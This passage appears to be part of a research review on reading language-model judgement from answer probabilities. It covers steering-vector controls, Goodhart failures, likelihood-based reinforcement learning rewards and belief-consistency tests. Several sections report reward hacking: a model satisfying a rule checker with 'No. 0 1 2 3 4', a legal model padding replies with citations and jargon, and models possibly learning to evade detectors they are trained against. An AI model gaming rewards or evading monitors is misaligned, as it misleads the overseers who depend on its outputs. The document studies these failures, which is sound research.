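Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a more general test. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past, and Llama-3.1-8B ten examples of translating English into Spanish. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt, which paired the examples with the wrong outputs so that the task was no longer clear. They built a steering vector from correct prompts, added it while the model read a shuffled one, and measured how much this changed the difference in log-probability between the right answer and an alternative.

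To make the models comparable, they divided this change by the gain from a more thorough intervention, in which they copied activations from the correct prompt into every later layer. A normalised effect of 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much as the thorough intervention. They also added other vectors of the same length:

| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
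| Different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Qwen, the right vector had no advantage over the different-task vector, so its effect wasn't specific to the task. The different-task vector wasn't clearly better either, since the uncertainty ranges for 0.544 and 0.665 overlap. In Llama, the different-task vector had no effect, so the right vector's effect did depend on the task. A comparison with only the random direction would have made the effect seem task-specific in both models.

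The two controls rule out different explanations. A random direction among thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses, so adding one mostly shows what a change of that size does by itself. Researchers make a wrong-task vector the same way as the right one, from the same kind of prompt, so the two may share general effects, such as a stronger tendency to give a short answer. Only the difference between their effects can count as evidence about the task.

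*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used only random vectors, but its tasks would suit this control well. Yes means that something is wrong with the sentence in the anachronism questions, but that the statement is plausible in the sports questions. If a vector that promotes yes on one task merely promotes the word, it should also promote yes on the other. If it represents implausibility, it should promote no on the other. When the researchers applied a logit lens to w, "impossible" was among the top five words for yes on anachronisms in three of the five models, which favours the implausibility explanation. Many of the other top words were meaningless fragments, so the lens alone can't settle which explanation is right.

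### Following the answer or the label

Shih and colleagues also applied a label swap to the steering effect. They assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, and then reversed the assignment. Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the log-odds of label 0 over label 1 when 0 is right, and g₁ the same quantity when 1 is right. Then

part that follows the right answer = (g₀ − g₁)/2

part that stays with the label = (g₀ + g₁)/2

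The first part was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama. It would have been positive if the vectors had strengthened whichever answer was right. The second part was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama, so in Qwen most of the effect stayed with a literal label. Without steering, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%.

The vectors were also 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for a shuffled prompt and a correct one. When scaled down to that length, they had normalised effects of only 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer alone also did almost nothing. So the large vectors weren't restoring the state that the model reaches at that layer when it reads correct examples. The researchers tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well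 there, so other vectors may behave differently.

Steering vectors that help on average can still do nothing, or backfire, on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes such vectors in a study of 36 sets of two-choice questions. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts. They pointed in distinct directions yet worked about equally well, so a vector that works needn't be the one direction in which the model represents the behaviour.

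### Changing what the model computes from

In one experiment from the same paper by Shih and colleagues, an edit did behave like a change of state. They trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. Part of the position was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text.

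The model then applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. A vector that only promoted a particular answer would have produced that answer regardless of the next move. The evidence comes from an artificial task that the researchers had trained the model to do by writing out each state, and an opinion about an election is unlikely to be represented in only one or two dimensions. But researchers need this kind of result before they can claim that steering changed what a model judges to be true.

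### What internal readouts add

Activations can reveal things that output probabilities don't. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The Jacobian lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the output probabilities at that point were for the rest of the word "crookedly". Editing activations can also test causes, which reading probabilities can't do.

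Internal readouts share errors with the answer probability wherever they depend on the same tokens. In *Look at the Text*, for example, Gemma 7B's first-token letters often didn't match its written answers. A probe trained on those letters would learn to predict them, so it would tend to agree with the first-token readout even where that readout was wrong. A similar caution applies to *Reasoning Theater*, which trained its probes on the models' final answers.

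The prompt is another shared source of error. The activations at the colon before an answer depend on the wording and the order of the options, as the answer probabilities do. The adjective test shows that changing the question can change what a lens displays for identical text. A researcher who gets the same answer from a probe, a lens and a token probability on one prompt has measured the model's response to that prompt in three ways. Repeating the internal measurement with the question reworded and the labels swapped would give better evidence of the model's judgement.

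## What happens when the readout becomes a target

A researcher who tests several prompts, probes or steering vectors usually keeps the one with the best score. A developer can also train a model to raise the score. In both cases the answer probability has become a target, and it may rise for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement.

### Picking the best of twenty

Suppose a researcher tests twenty steering vectors, none of which has any effect. For each vector, the researcher averages the change in the probability of "Yes" over a sample of questions, and this average has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Most of the twenty results will lie within a few points of zero, but the highest will be about 9 points on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average best result depends only on the standard error and the number of attempts:

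| Vectors tested | Average best result when none has an effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 15.2 points |

A rise of 9.3 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the researcher had tested only one vector for an increase. With twenty useless vectors, the chance that at least one passes this test is 64%. The figures are lower if the errors are correlated, for example when the researcher compares every vector with the same baseline run. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of twenty shows an average rise of 6.6 points.

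Choosing the highest score still makes sense when some vectors work. Suppose the true effects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring of twenty vectors then scores 13.2 points on average, while its true effect averages 6.6. The researcher has probably found a good vector but will report twice its true effect.

The remedy is to retest the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it. Luck on the first questions doesn't carry over, so a useless vector will average zero on the retest. But the researcher has to choose the winner before retesting. Someone who retests the top five and reports the best result is selecting again, and the best of five useless vectors will appear to add another 5.8 points on average.

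Retesting a vector on fresh questions corrects only for luck in the first test. A vector that makes "Yes" more likely after any question will also pass, so the researcher still needs the wrong-task vectors and label swaps already described for steering.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. They use "proxy" for the quantity someone optimises and "goal" for what that person actually wants.

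The twenty vectors are a case of regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so choosing the highest proxy favours cases where the error is large. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. Halving the 13.2 points above is such a discount, but it requires a reasonable estimate of how much the true effects vary.

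In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Suppose a renormalised score for "Yes" agrees well with a model's written answers on ordinary prompts. A researcher then searches thousands of unusual prompts for the highest score and finds one that scores 0.99. But the model is about to write a poem in response to that prompt, and "Yes" and "No" have a combined probability of one in a million.

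Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length alone produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a model might tend to open with a bare "Yes" when a question is easy, so a high first-token probability would be correlated with a correct answer. An answer cue that makes the model open with "Yes" more often would raise that probability without making the questions easier.

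Finally, somebody may deliberately game the proxy, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) lists as adversarial Goodhart. A developer who knows that a leaderboard reads only the first token could train a model to open with the right letter, whatever it writes next. The model could also game the proxy itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considered its own models too weak to do this but thought later ones might be able to. In general, a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

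### When optimisation harms the goal

Optimising an imperfect proxy can still improve the goal, and mathematicians have tried to work out when it does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. They represent optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds some threshold m, and then raising m. Much depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how likely extreme values are. In a light-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, extreme values quickly become very rare. In a heavy-tailed one, huge values remain fairly likely.

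If the goal and the error both follow bell curves around zero, and the goal varies more than the error, then for high thresholds

average G among cases with M > m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a goal variance of 4, an error variance of 1 and no covariance, each extra point on the proxy brings 0.8 points of the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still falls towards zero, because those cases have nearly the same proxy score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, since the goal keeps rising. So the loss of correlation among the top candidates doesn't show that selection has stopped working.

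A heavy-tailed error is more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. A heavy-tailed error produces the weak form when it is independent of the goal and the goal has a light tail. The highest proxy scores then come from huge errors, and raising the proxy threshold no longer improves the goal.

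The 2025 paper adds an example of the strong form, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. For high thresholds, the average goal is approximately

(η / m)^(b−1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b now describes the shape of the error's tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter, and it eventually approaches zero, its minimum. A larger b means a lighter tail, yet it makes the goal fall faster. The weight of the tail therefore doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The harm in this example also depends on the link between large errors and low goals, which Majka and El-Mhamdi built in.

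The theorems concern unlimited optimisation, and an answer probability can't exceed 1, but the same reasoning roughly applies to log-odds, which have no upper limit. Suppose a researcher tries a thousand interventions on the log-odds of yes. Five of them only promote the word "Yes", and each adds 10. The rest change how the model weighs the question, and none adds more than 2. If the researcher picks at random from the better half, the intervention will usually be one that changes how the model weighs the question, but the one that adds the most is certain to be one of the five.

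### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

Reinforcement learning optimizes a readout far harder than a search through twenty vectors does. The model writes many replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. On mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. In law or chemistry, right answers take too many forms for simple rules to check, so several groups have used the model's own probability for a known reference answer as the reward.

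Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The software then puts the reference answer a* after the reasoning and computes its probability:

VeriFree reward = P(a* | x, z)

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the reference answer's n tokens instead of multiplying them. They then subtract the same average computed without any reasoning, and limit the result to between 0 and 1:

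RLPR reward = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n − (the same average without reasoning)

A third option is the logarithm of the VeriFree reward:

log-probability reward = log P(a* | x, z)

VeriFree has a close connection to ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose that, after reasoning z, the model samples an answer a and receives 1 if it matches a* exactly and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is the sum over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability:

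Σ P(a | x, z) × [1 if a = a*, otherwise 0] = P(a* | x, z)

Every term except the one for a* is zero, so the sum is the probability of the reference answer. Averaging this probability over the reasoning traces the model might write gives the model's overall rate of exact matches.

If the reference answer has a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning, a sampled answer earns a reward of 1 three times in ten, while VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the noise from sampling the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this noise never increases the variance of the training signal and usually reduces it.

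This reward therefore can't drift away from sampled exact-match accuracy on the training questions, because the two have the same expected value. The software has to score the complete answer, including its ending, for the reasons given earlier for answers such as 1 and 12. The guarantee doesn't extend to other questions, but results on separate benchmarks were encouraging. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, before training and 67.2% after VeriFree. Training with a second model to judge correctness gave 65.9%.

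They also found that the average probability of the reference answers correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro during training, at 0.82, and concluded that this probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that improve over the same training run will be correlated. The benchmark gain is better evidence that training on this readout improved the answers.

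### Where gaps enter

The reward doesn't equal accuracy if it averages the token probabilities, because that average isn't the probability of the answer. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.02 and then "Zealand" 0.98, it writes "New Zealand" about 2% of the time, but its reward is 0.50.

Yu and colleagues averaged the token probabilities instead of multiplying them because the product is very sensitive to single tokens. In their example, two answers have first-token probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, and both have 0.7 and 0.9 for the remaining tokens. The products differ by a factor of five, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. The average is the fairer score when the first probability is low only because the model could have chosen a synonym.

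Replacing the average with a product in RLPR cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, while VeriFree averaged 49.4% when the RLPR researchers ran it. A reward with a gap can therefore train a better model than a reward without one, especially on long answers with many acceptable wordings. VeriFree's training data excluded answers of seven tokens or more.

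If the software inserts a fixed cue such as "The answer is" at a point where the model would write those words only 10% of the time, a probability of 0.9 after the cue describes a situation that the model seldom reaches. Training on that probability may improve the forced answer more than the answers that users see. VeriFree largely avoids this problem because the model writes the opening of the answer tag itself. Zhou and colleagues also had to cut the text before the tag's final bracket, because the tokeniser might merge that bracket with different adjacent characters in the sampled and reference answers. Cutting at the visible end of the tag made training unstable.

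The derivation also assumes that only one string is correct. If the reference is "8/5", a model that writes "8/5" half the time and "1.6" another 40% of the time is right 90% of the time but receives a reward of 0.5. Training could raise the reward to 0.9 just by teaching the model to write fractions. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect by adding equivalent answers to a mathematics training set. This improved the results only slightly, so accepting only one wording seems to do little harm, at least for short mathematical answers.

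### Accuracy without honest doubt

Even with none of these gaps, training on the probability of the right answer can spoil the number as a measure of confidence. Suppose the model can't tell two kinds of question apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, its average VeriFree reward is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the model always gives A a probability of 1, its average reward under VeriFree is 0.60, the highest possible, even though A is wrong four times in ten. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards have the same effect, since their average is the same. The average log-probability reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, whereas certainty in a wrong answer earns minus infinity.

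*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen. The table shows the Qwen model's results on MATH, the set of competition problems. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answers, so it is lower when the model gives them more probability. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the reference answer directly, without reasoning.

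| Training method | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average probability per token | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

All four rewards gave similar accuracy when the model always wrote its most likely token. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, accuracy was 11 percentage points lower with the log-probability reward than with the right-or-wrong reward. We would expect this from the two-answer example, where a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 is right 60% of the time if it always picks A, but only 52% of the time if it samples.

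Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that log-probability training smooths the model's predictions and the other rewards sharpen them. Their perplexity results support this. A model trained with the log-probability reward keeps some probability on other plausible answers, so it is penalized less when its first choice is wrong. This may matter more than a few points of accuracy to anyone who wants to read confidence from an answer probability.

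### When reasoning gets shorter

The same study tested two sets of questions with long answers that a program can't check, one of mathematical proofs and one of general requests such as writing tasks. The plain probability reward barely works on these, because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is almost zero. At Qwen's initial average log-probability of about −1.18 per token, a proof of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹. A tenfold increase in that probability barely changes the reward, but it raises the log-probability by 2.3, the same amount as a tenfold increase from 0.1.

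Log-probability rewards did succeed here in raising the probability of the reference texts as much as supervised fine-tuning did. On proofs, Qwen reached an average log-probability of −1.017 per token with both methods. The paper concludes that log-probability was the only kind of reward to perform well in every setting. That is fair if performing well means matching the better of the standard methods, though log-probability rewards clearly fell short on sampled mathematics answers.

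However, the models had almost stopped reasoning on proofs. Llama's average reasoning length fell from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's fell from 226 to 5, including the tokens that mark the format. Training with a log-probability reward had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. On mathematics with short, checkable answers, reasoning also shortened at first but then recovered. Qwen finished with 381 tokens on MATH, up from 222 before training. The right-or-wrong and plain probability rewards did not cause this initial shortening on these problems.

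Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they found that, before training, longer reasoning was correlated with a lower log-probability of the correct answer. Rewarding log-probability would therefore push the model towards shorter reasoning early on. The plain probability reward showed no such correlation, perhaps because small probabilities are all close to zero.

The researchers offer two hypotheses for why reasoning never recovered on the long answers. Long reasoning may be harder to learn because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped, but this doesn't explain why the dip on mathematics appeared with one reward and not the other. Alternatively, the model may be able to do the necessary computation while writing a long answer, so separate reasoning adds little. They haven't tested this second explanation.

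They tried to keep the reasoning long by penalising short reasoning or by penalising departures from the original model more heavily. Both methods prevented the dip in length but made performance worse. First training the model to write answers after its reasoning kept the length stable, but the final results only matched supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, earlier work with a related reward beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

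Zhou and colleagues have a different concern about the log-probability reward. They suspect it teaches the model to give answers that don't match its reasoning. Part of each training step directly raises the probability of the reference answer. VeriFree weights this part by the answer's current probability, so it has little effect after bad reasoning, but log-probability training always gives it full weight. If the model reasons its way to 7 apples and the right answer is 6, log-probability training still pushes it to answer 6 after that reasoning. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the probability of a correct answer could rise while the written reasoning becomes a worse guide to the answer. The shortening of the reasoning doesn't prove this, but it may mean that the model no longer needs its reasoning, which would be consistent with their suspicion.

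It is also hard to say whether the results on long answers are a Goodhart failure. The study judged them only by the probability of the reference texts, and a proof can be good without resembling the reference. Someone would have to read the models' proofs, or check them another way, to find out whether they got better.

### When the model chooses the text that gets scored

In all these methods, the software measures the probability of an answer from the training data, so a model can't raise its reward by switching to a string that is easier to predict. It could do so if the reward were the probability of its own reply.

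*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that come with a rule a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A reply can satisfy the rule without answering the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well without a rule, but when the researchers added the five-numbers rule, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checking program gave this reply full marks.

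Training with the program as the only reward made such replies more common. The researchers therefore added a bonus for replies that the original model would have found likely given the request without the rule. For a reply of n tokens, they computed

ℓ = (log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

with a frozen copy of the original model, and added 0.1 × exp(ℓ) to the reward whenever the reply obeyed at least one rule. The idea was that a reply that ignores the request should be unlikely. For Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 10:

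| Training | Rules obeyed | Quality | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rule check plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Bonus only within a set range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus raised the likelihood well above its original level, but quality fell further. The model had learned to repeat itself, and the share of two-token sequences in a reply that were distinct dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. Repeated text is very predictable, so it raises the average log-probability per token. If the first 100 tokens average −1.5 and the next 900 repeat them at −0.1 each, the average for the whole reply rises to −0.24, although its total probability falls.

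The rule check alone reduced quality from 3.98 to 2.16, so the likelihood bonus isn't responsible for the whole fall to 1.91. The bonus didn't restore quality, and it replaced very short replies with long, repetitive ones.

Yoon and colleagues' solution, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a set range. Before training, the original model writes one reply to the request with the rule and one without it, and the likelihoods of these two replies set the lower and upper limits. A reply within the limits receives a fixed bonus if it obeys at least one rule, a reply below them receives only the ordinary reward, and a reply above them receives nothing. The model therefore gains nothing by making its replies more predictable than a natural answer. This is a sensible defence against extremal Goodhart because it keeps the readout in a range where the original model produced reasonable text.

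Removing only the upper limit lowered quality from 4.01 to 3.51 and lengthened replies from 550 to 780 tokens. This is better evidence that excessive likelihood does harm than the comparison with the untrained model. CALIF protects quality, but its model obeyed far fewer rules than one trained on the rule check alone. Across five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of rules obeyed from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at about its original level. Training on the rule check alone raised the share to 44.9%, but average quality dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

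### A diagnostic that failed with the reward

Developers often track a second score during training to catch a reward that has gone wrong. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how that score can fail too. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The second score can fail in the same way with any reward, including an answer probability.

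Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because most replies no longer contained a readable answer. The share with a readable "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% after. Many answers may have been cut off, because the prompt asked for the answer at the end, replies were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether answers were cut off or the model learned not to commit to one, and they ran the training only once.

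The model was right on 65.7% of the questions it still answered, up from 55.6%, but it answered only about 35. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with five answers left. The study therefore can't show whether the model had kept its legal ability. A renormalised readout of "Yes" and "No" would have hidden the missing answers.

Sahoo and Shenk had designed a diagnostic called the Confidence Theater Score to detect replies that only look like legal expertise. It ranges from 0 to 1 and uses the same three features as the reward, with length dominating. The score varied between replies before training, but afterwards nearly every reply scored close to 1, whether its answer was right, wrong or missing, so the score could no longer separate good replies from bad ones. They conclude that a diagnostic has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

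A check on the fabricated-looking citations did no better. All 12 case names that the software extracted after training had a plausible form, but the check did not compare them with a database of real cases.

Checking the model's answers against the correct ones revealed the problem early. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward was still rising.

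## How to test a readout against other evidence of the model's judgement

To test whether a readout reflects a model's judgement, a researcher has to compare it with other things the model does, such as the decisions it makes, the answers it writes when asked in another way, and how those answers change with new evidence. An answer key exposed the bad legal reward early, but it works only for questions with known answers, and it measures whether the model is right. A model can judge a question consistently and still be wrong.

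How closely a readout must agree with other evidence depends on what the researcher is claiming. The claim may be that the model gives one statement more credence than another (ranking), that an intervention such as a steering vector raised or lowered the model's credence in a statement (change), or that this credence has a particular value, such as 70% (absolute level). A readout can be good enough to support a ranking claim but useless for a claim about absolute level.

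### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state inside a model should meet to count as a belief. Accuracy means the state tracks the truth on questions the model ought to be able to answer. Coherence means it stays consistent across rewordings and logical combinations, so that a strong belief in "Paris is in France" goes with a weak one in "Paris is not in France". Uniformity means the same decoding method works for all subjects, including cities and numbers. Use means the state guides the model's output. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

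The criteria concern internal states that a probe might find, but they also suit answer probabilities, and they show why a single check is weak. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to be accurate on simple statements, but when Herrmann and Levinstein, in earlier work, added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on one set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. Coherence alone is not enough either, because too many properties other than truth are coherent. For example, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true". The proof by Farquhar and colleagues described earlier supports a similar conclusion.

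Accuracy also has a practical limit, since researchers can test it only on settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes many of the claims we would most like to ask models about, such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Tests of use don't have this limit, because researchers can compare a model's answers with its decisions without knowing which answers are correct.

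### Whether decisions follow the reported probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn the use criterion into two tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has some condition, then ask it in a separate conversation to choose an action for the same patient. The separation keeps the first answer from influencing the second.

One test is whether the reported probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient:

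P(ill | report, decision) = P(ill | report)

Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of 200 patients and decides to treat 100 of them. Of these, 45 turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the 100 untreated patients. The reported probability is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 were ill. But illness was three times as common among the patients the model chose to treat, so its decisions drew on information that the reported probability left out. Unlike a simple comparison of answers and decisions, this test requires data on which patients were ill.

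The other test is whether the model's decisions change with its reported probability. If the model can either treat a patient or not, the share of patients it treats should rise as that probability rises. Both tests are necessary, because a model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the first one.

The tests require no assumptions about the model's goals, which helps because nobody can be sure what those goals are. Yamin and colleagues prove that a decision-maker would pass both tests, whatever its goals, if it really held the reported belief and tended to choose actions with a higher expected value, even if its choices were somewhat random. On diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

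A model can fail the first test, however, simply because it rounds its reports. If it estimates 26% for one patient and 34% for another but writes "30%" for both, its decisions will separate the patients better than its reports do. This gap can be explained without a second belief, because the reports are a coarse measurement of the same belief that guides the decisions.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

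In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for this by treating every answer as a noisy reading of one hidden number. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

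For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, consisting of one numerical probability, two choices from five categories (such as "very unlikely" to "very likely"), and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was simply whether to act, for example by screening the patient. The other 12 specified a probability threshold for acting, how bad one kind of error was compared with another, or the terms of a bet.

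The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief. The probability of saying yes to decision j is

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where β_j is positive, so a higher belief always makes yes more likely. The α and β are fixed for each decision, and only z changes from case to case. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the model says yes 36% of the time when z is 0.2 and 80% of the time when z is 0.4. It is evenly split at a z of 0.25, which is its effective decision threshold. The numerical probability varies around z itself, and this gives z its scale.

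This formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode almost any behaviour in one number. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability-type answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability-type answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which extends the AUC to answers with more than two values. Guessing scores 0.5 on this index. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate when the formula was fitted on two domains and tested on the third, or fitted on two ways of framing a decision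 and tested on another.

### How much a stated probability captures

Asking 16 questions per case takes a lot of compute, so Smolin and Wilder also inferred the hidden number z from the numerical probability alone. For the best models, this retained over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the full set scored 0.90 and the single probability 0.87, the share retained would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. In weak models, the single probability was a much poorer summary of the answers, and z itself was less predictive.

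This is good evidence for using verbalised probabilities to rank cases, but weaker evidence about whether their level is right. Acting at a threshold of 20%, treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet that wins four points or loses one should all lead to the same decision, assuming no aversion to risk. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions nearly matched across these framings. Those of weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B didn't, and models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet. Their stated probabilities still tracked their decisions, but they didn't treat a stated 20% as 20% when they had to act on it.

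The result also may not apply to token probabilities, because the 90% figure describes a number the models wrote after being told to reason first. A researcher could add a first-token readout to the existing design as a seventeenth output and measure how well it predicts the other sixteen. That would be the most direct test of such a readout I can think of.

Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This hardly affected most models, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases remained for Llama 3.1 70B, and those may have been the easier ones. In the kidney-disease prompts, option A was always the choice to screen the patient or accept the bet. A constant preference for A would not harm the predictions, because α absorbs it, but it would shift the estimated thresholds.

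Even if z predicts well across formats, it may not measure the intended question. Lin's depression raters, for example, were highly consistent across symptoms whether or not their ratings were valid. Smolin and Wilder partly address this by checking whether decisions contain information about the true outcome beyond z, and they find little such information for the capable models.

### The case against a stable judgement

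Herrmann and Levinstein are "skeptical of our ability to find stable beliefs in LLMs from behaviour alone". Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by paying for good forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also noted in 2024 that models did little except produce text. They therefore recommend looking inside the model, but accept that this may not find beliefs either.

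Smolin and Wilder reply that people also contradict themselves and respond to framing, so we should ask how well a single degree of belief predicts a model's behaviour. I find this reply convincing for strong models on their three tasks. A number that predicts a dozen different decisions on new cases does much of what we expect of a belief. But the tasks all present the evidence in the prompt and ask for a single decision, and a model's views on an open political question may be less consistent.

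Another of their experiments partly supports the sceptic. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same passage.

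Part of the judgement therefore forms during the reasoning and may differ on another run. The share of variation can be the same whether the answers differed by two points or by twenty, so a researcher should also report the spread. Researchers need an average over many reasoning runs to support a claim about the model in general, and readings from the conversation in question to support a claim about a single conversation.

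### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Even if a model's answers agree perfectly now, new evidence may change them differently. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth.

They study this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who starts with every bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

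p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two coin tosses puts the probability of heads at 0.50, and so does one who has seen 32 heads in 64. If both then see 16 more tosses with 12 heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70, while the second's rises only to 45/82, or 0.55.

To measure weight in a model, Li and colleagues vary the share of heads in the old evidence, π, and in m new tosses, κ. They then fit

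prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

weight = m × a / S

Here *a* measures how much the old evidence still influences the prediction, and *S* measures how much the new evidence does. For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the weight is 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses. A readout that squeezes all its answers towards 0.5 shrinks *a* and *S* by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

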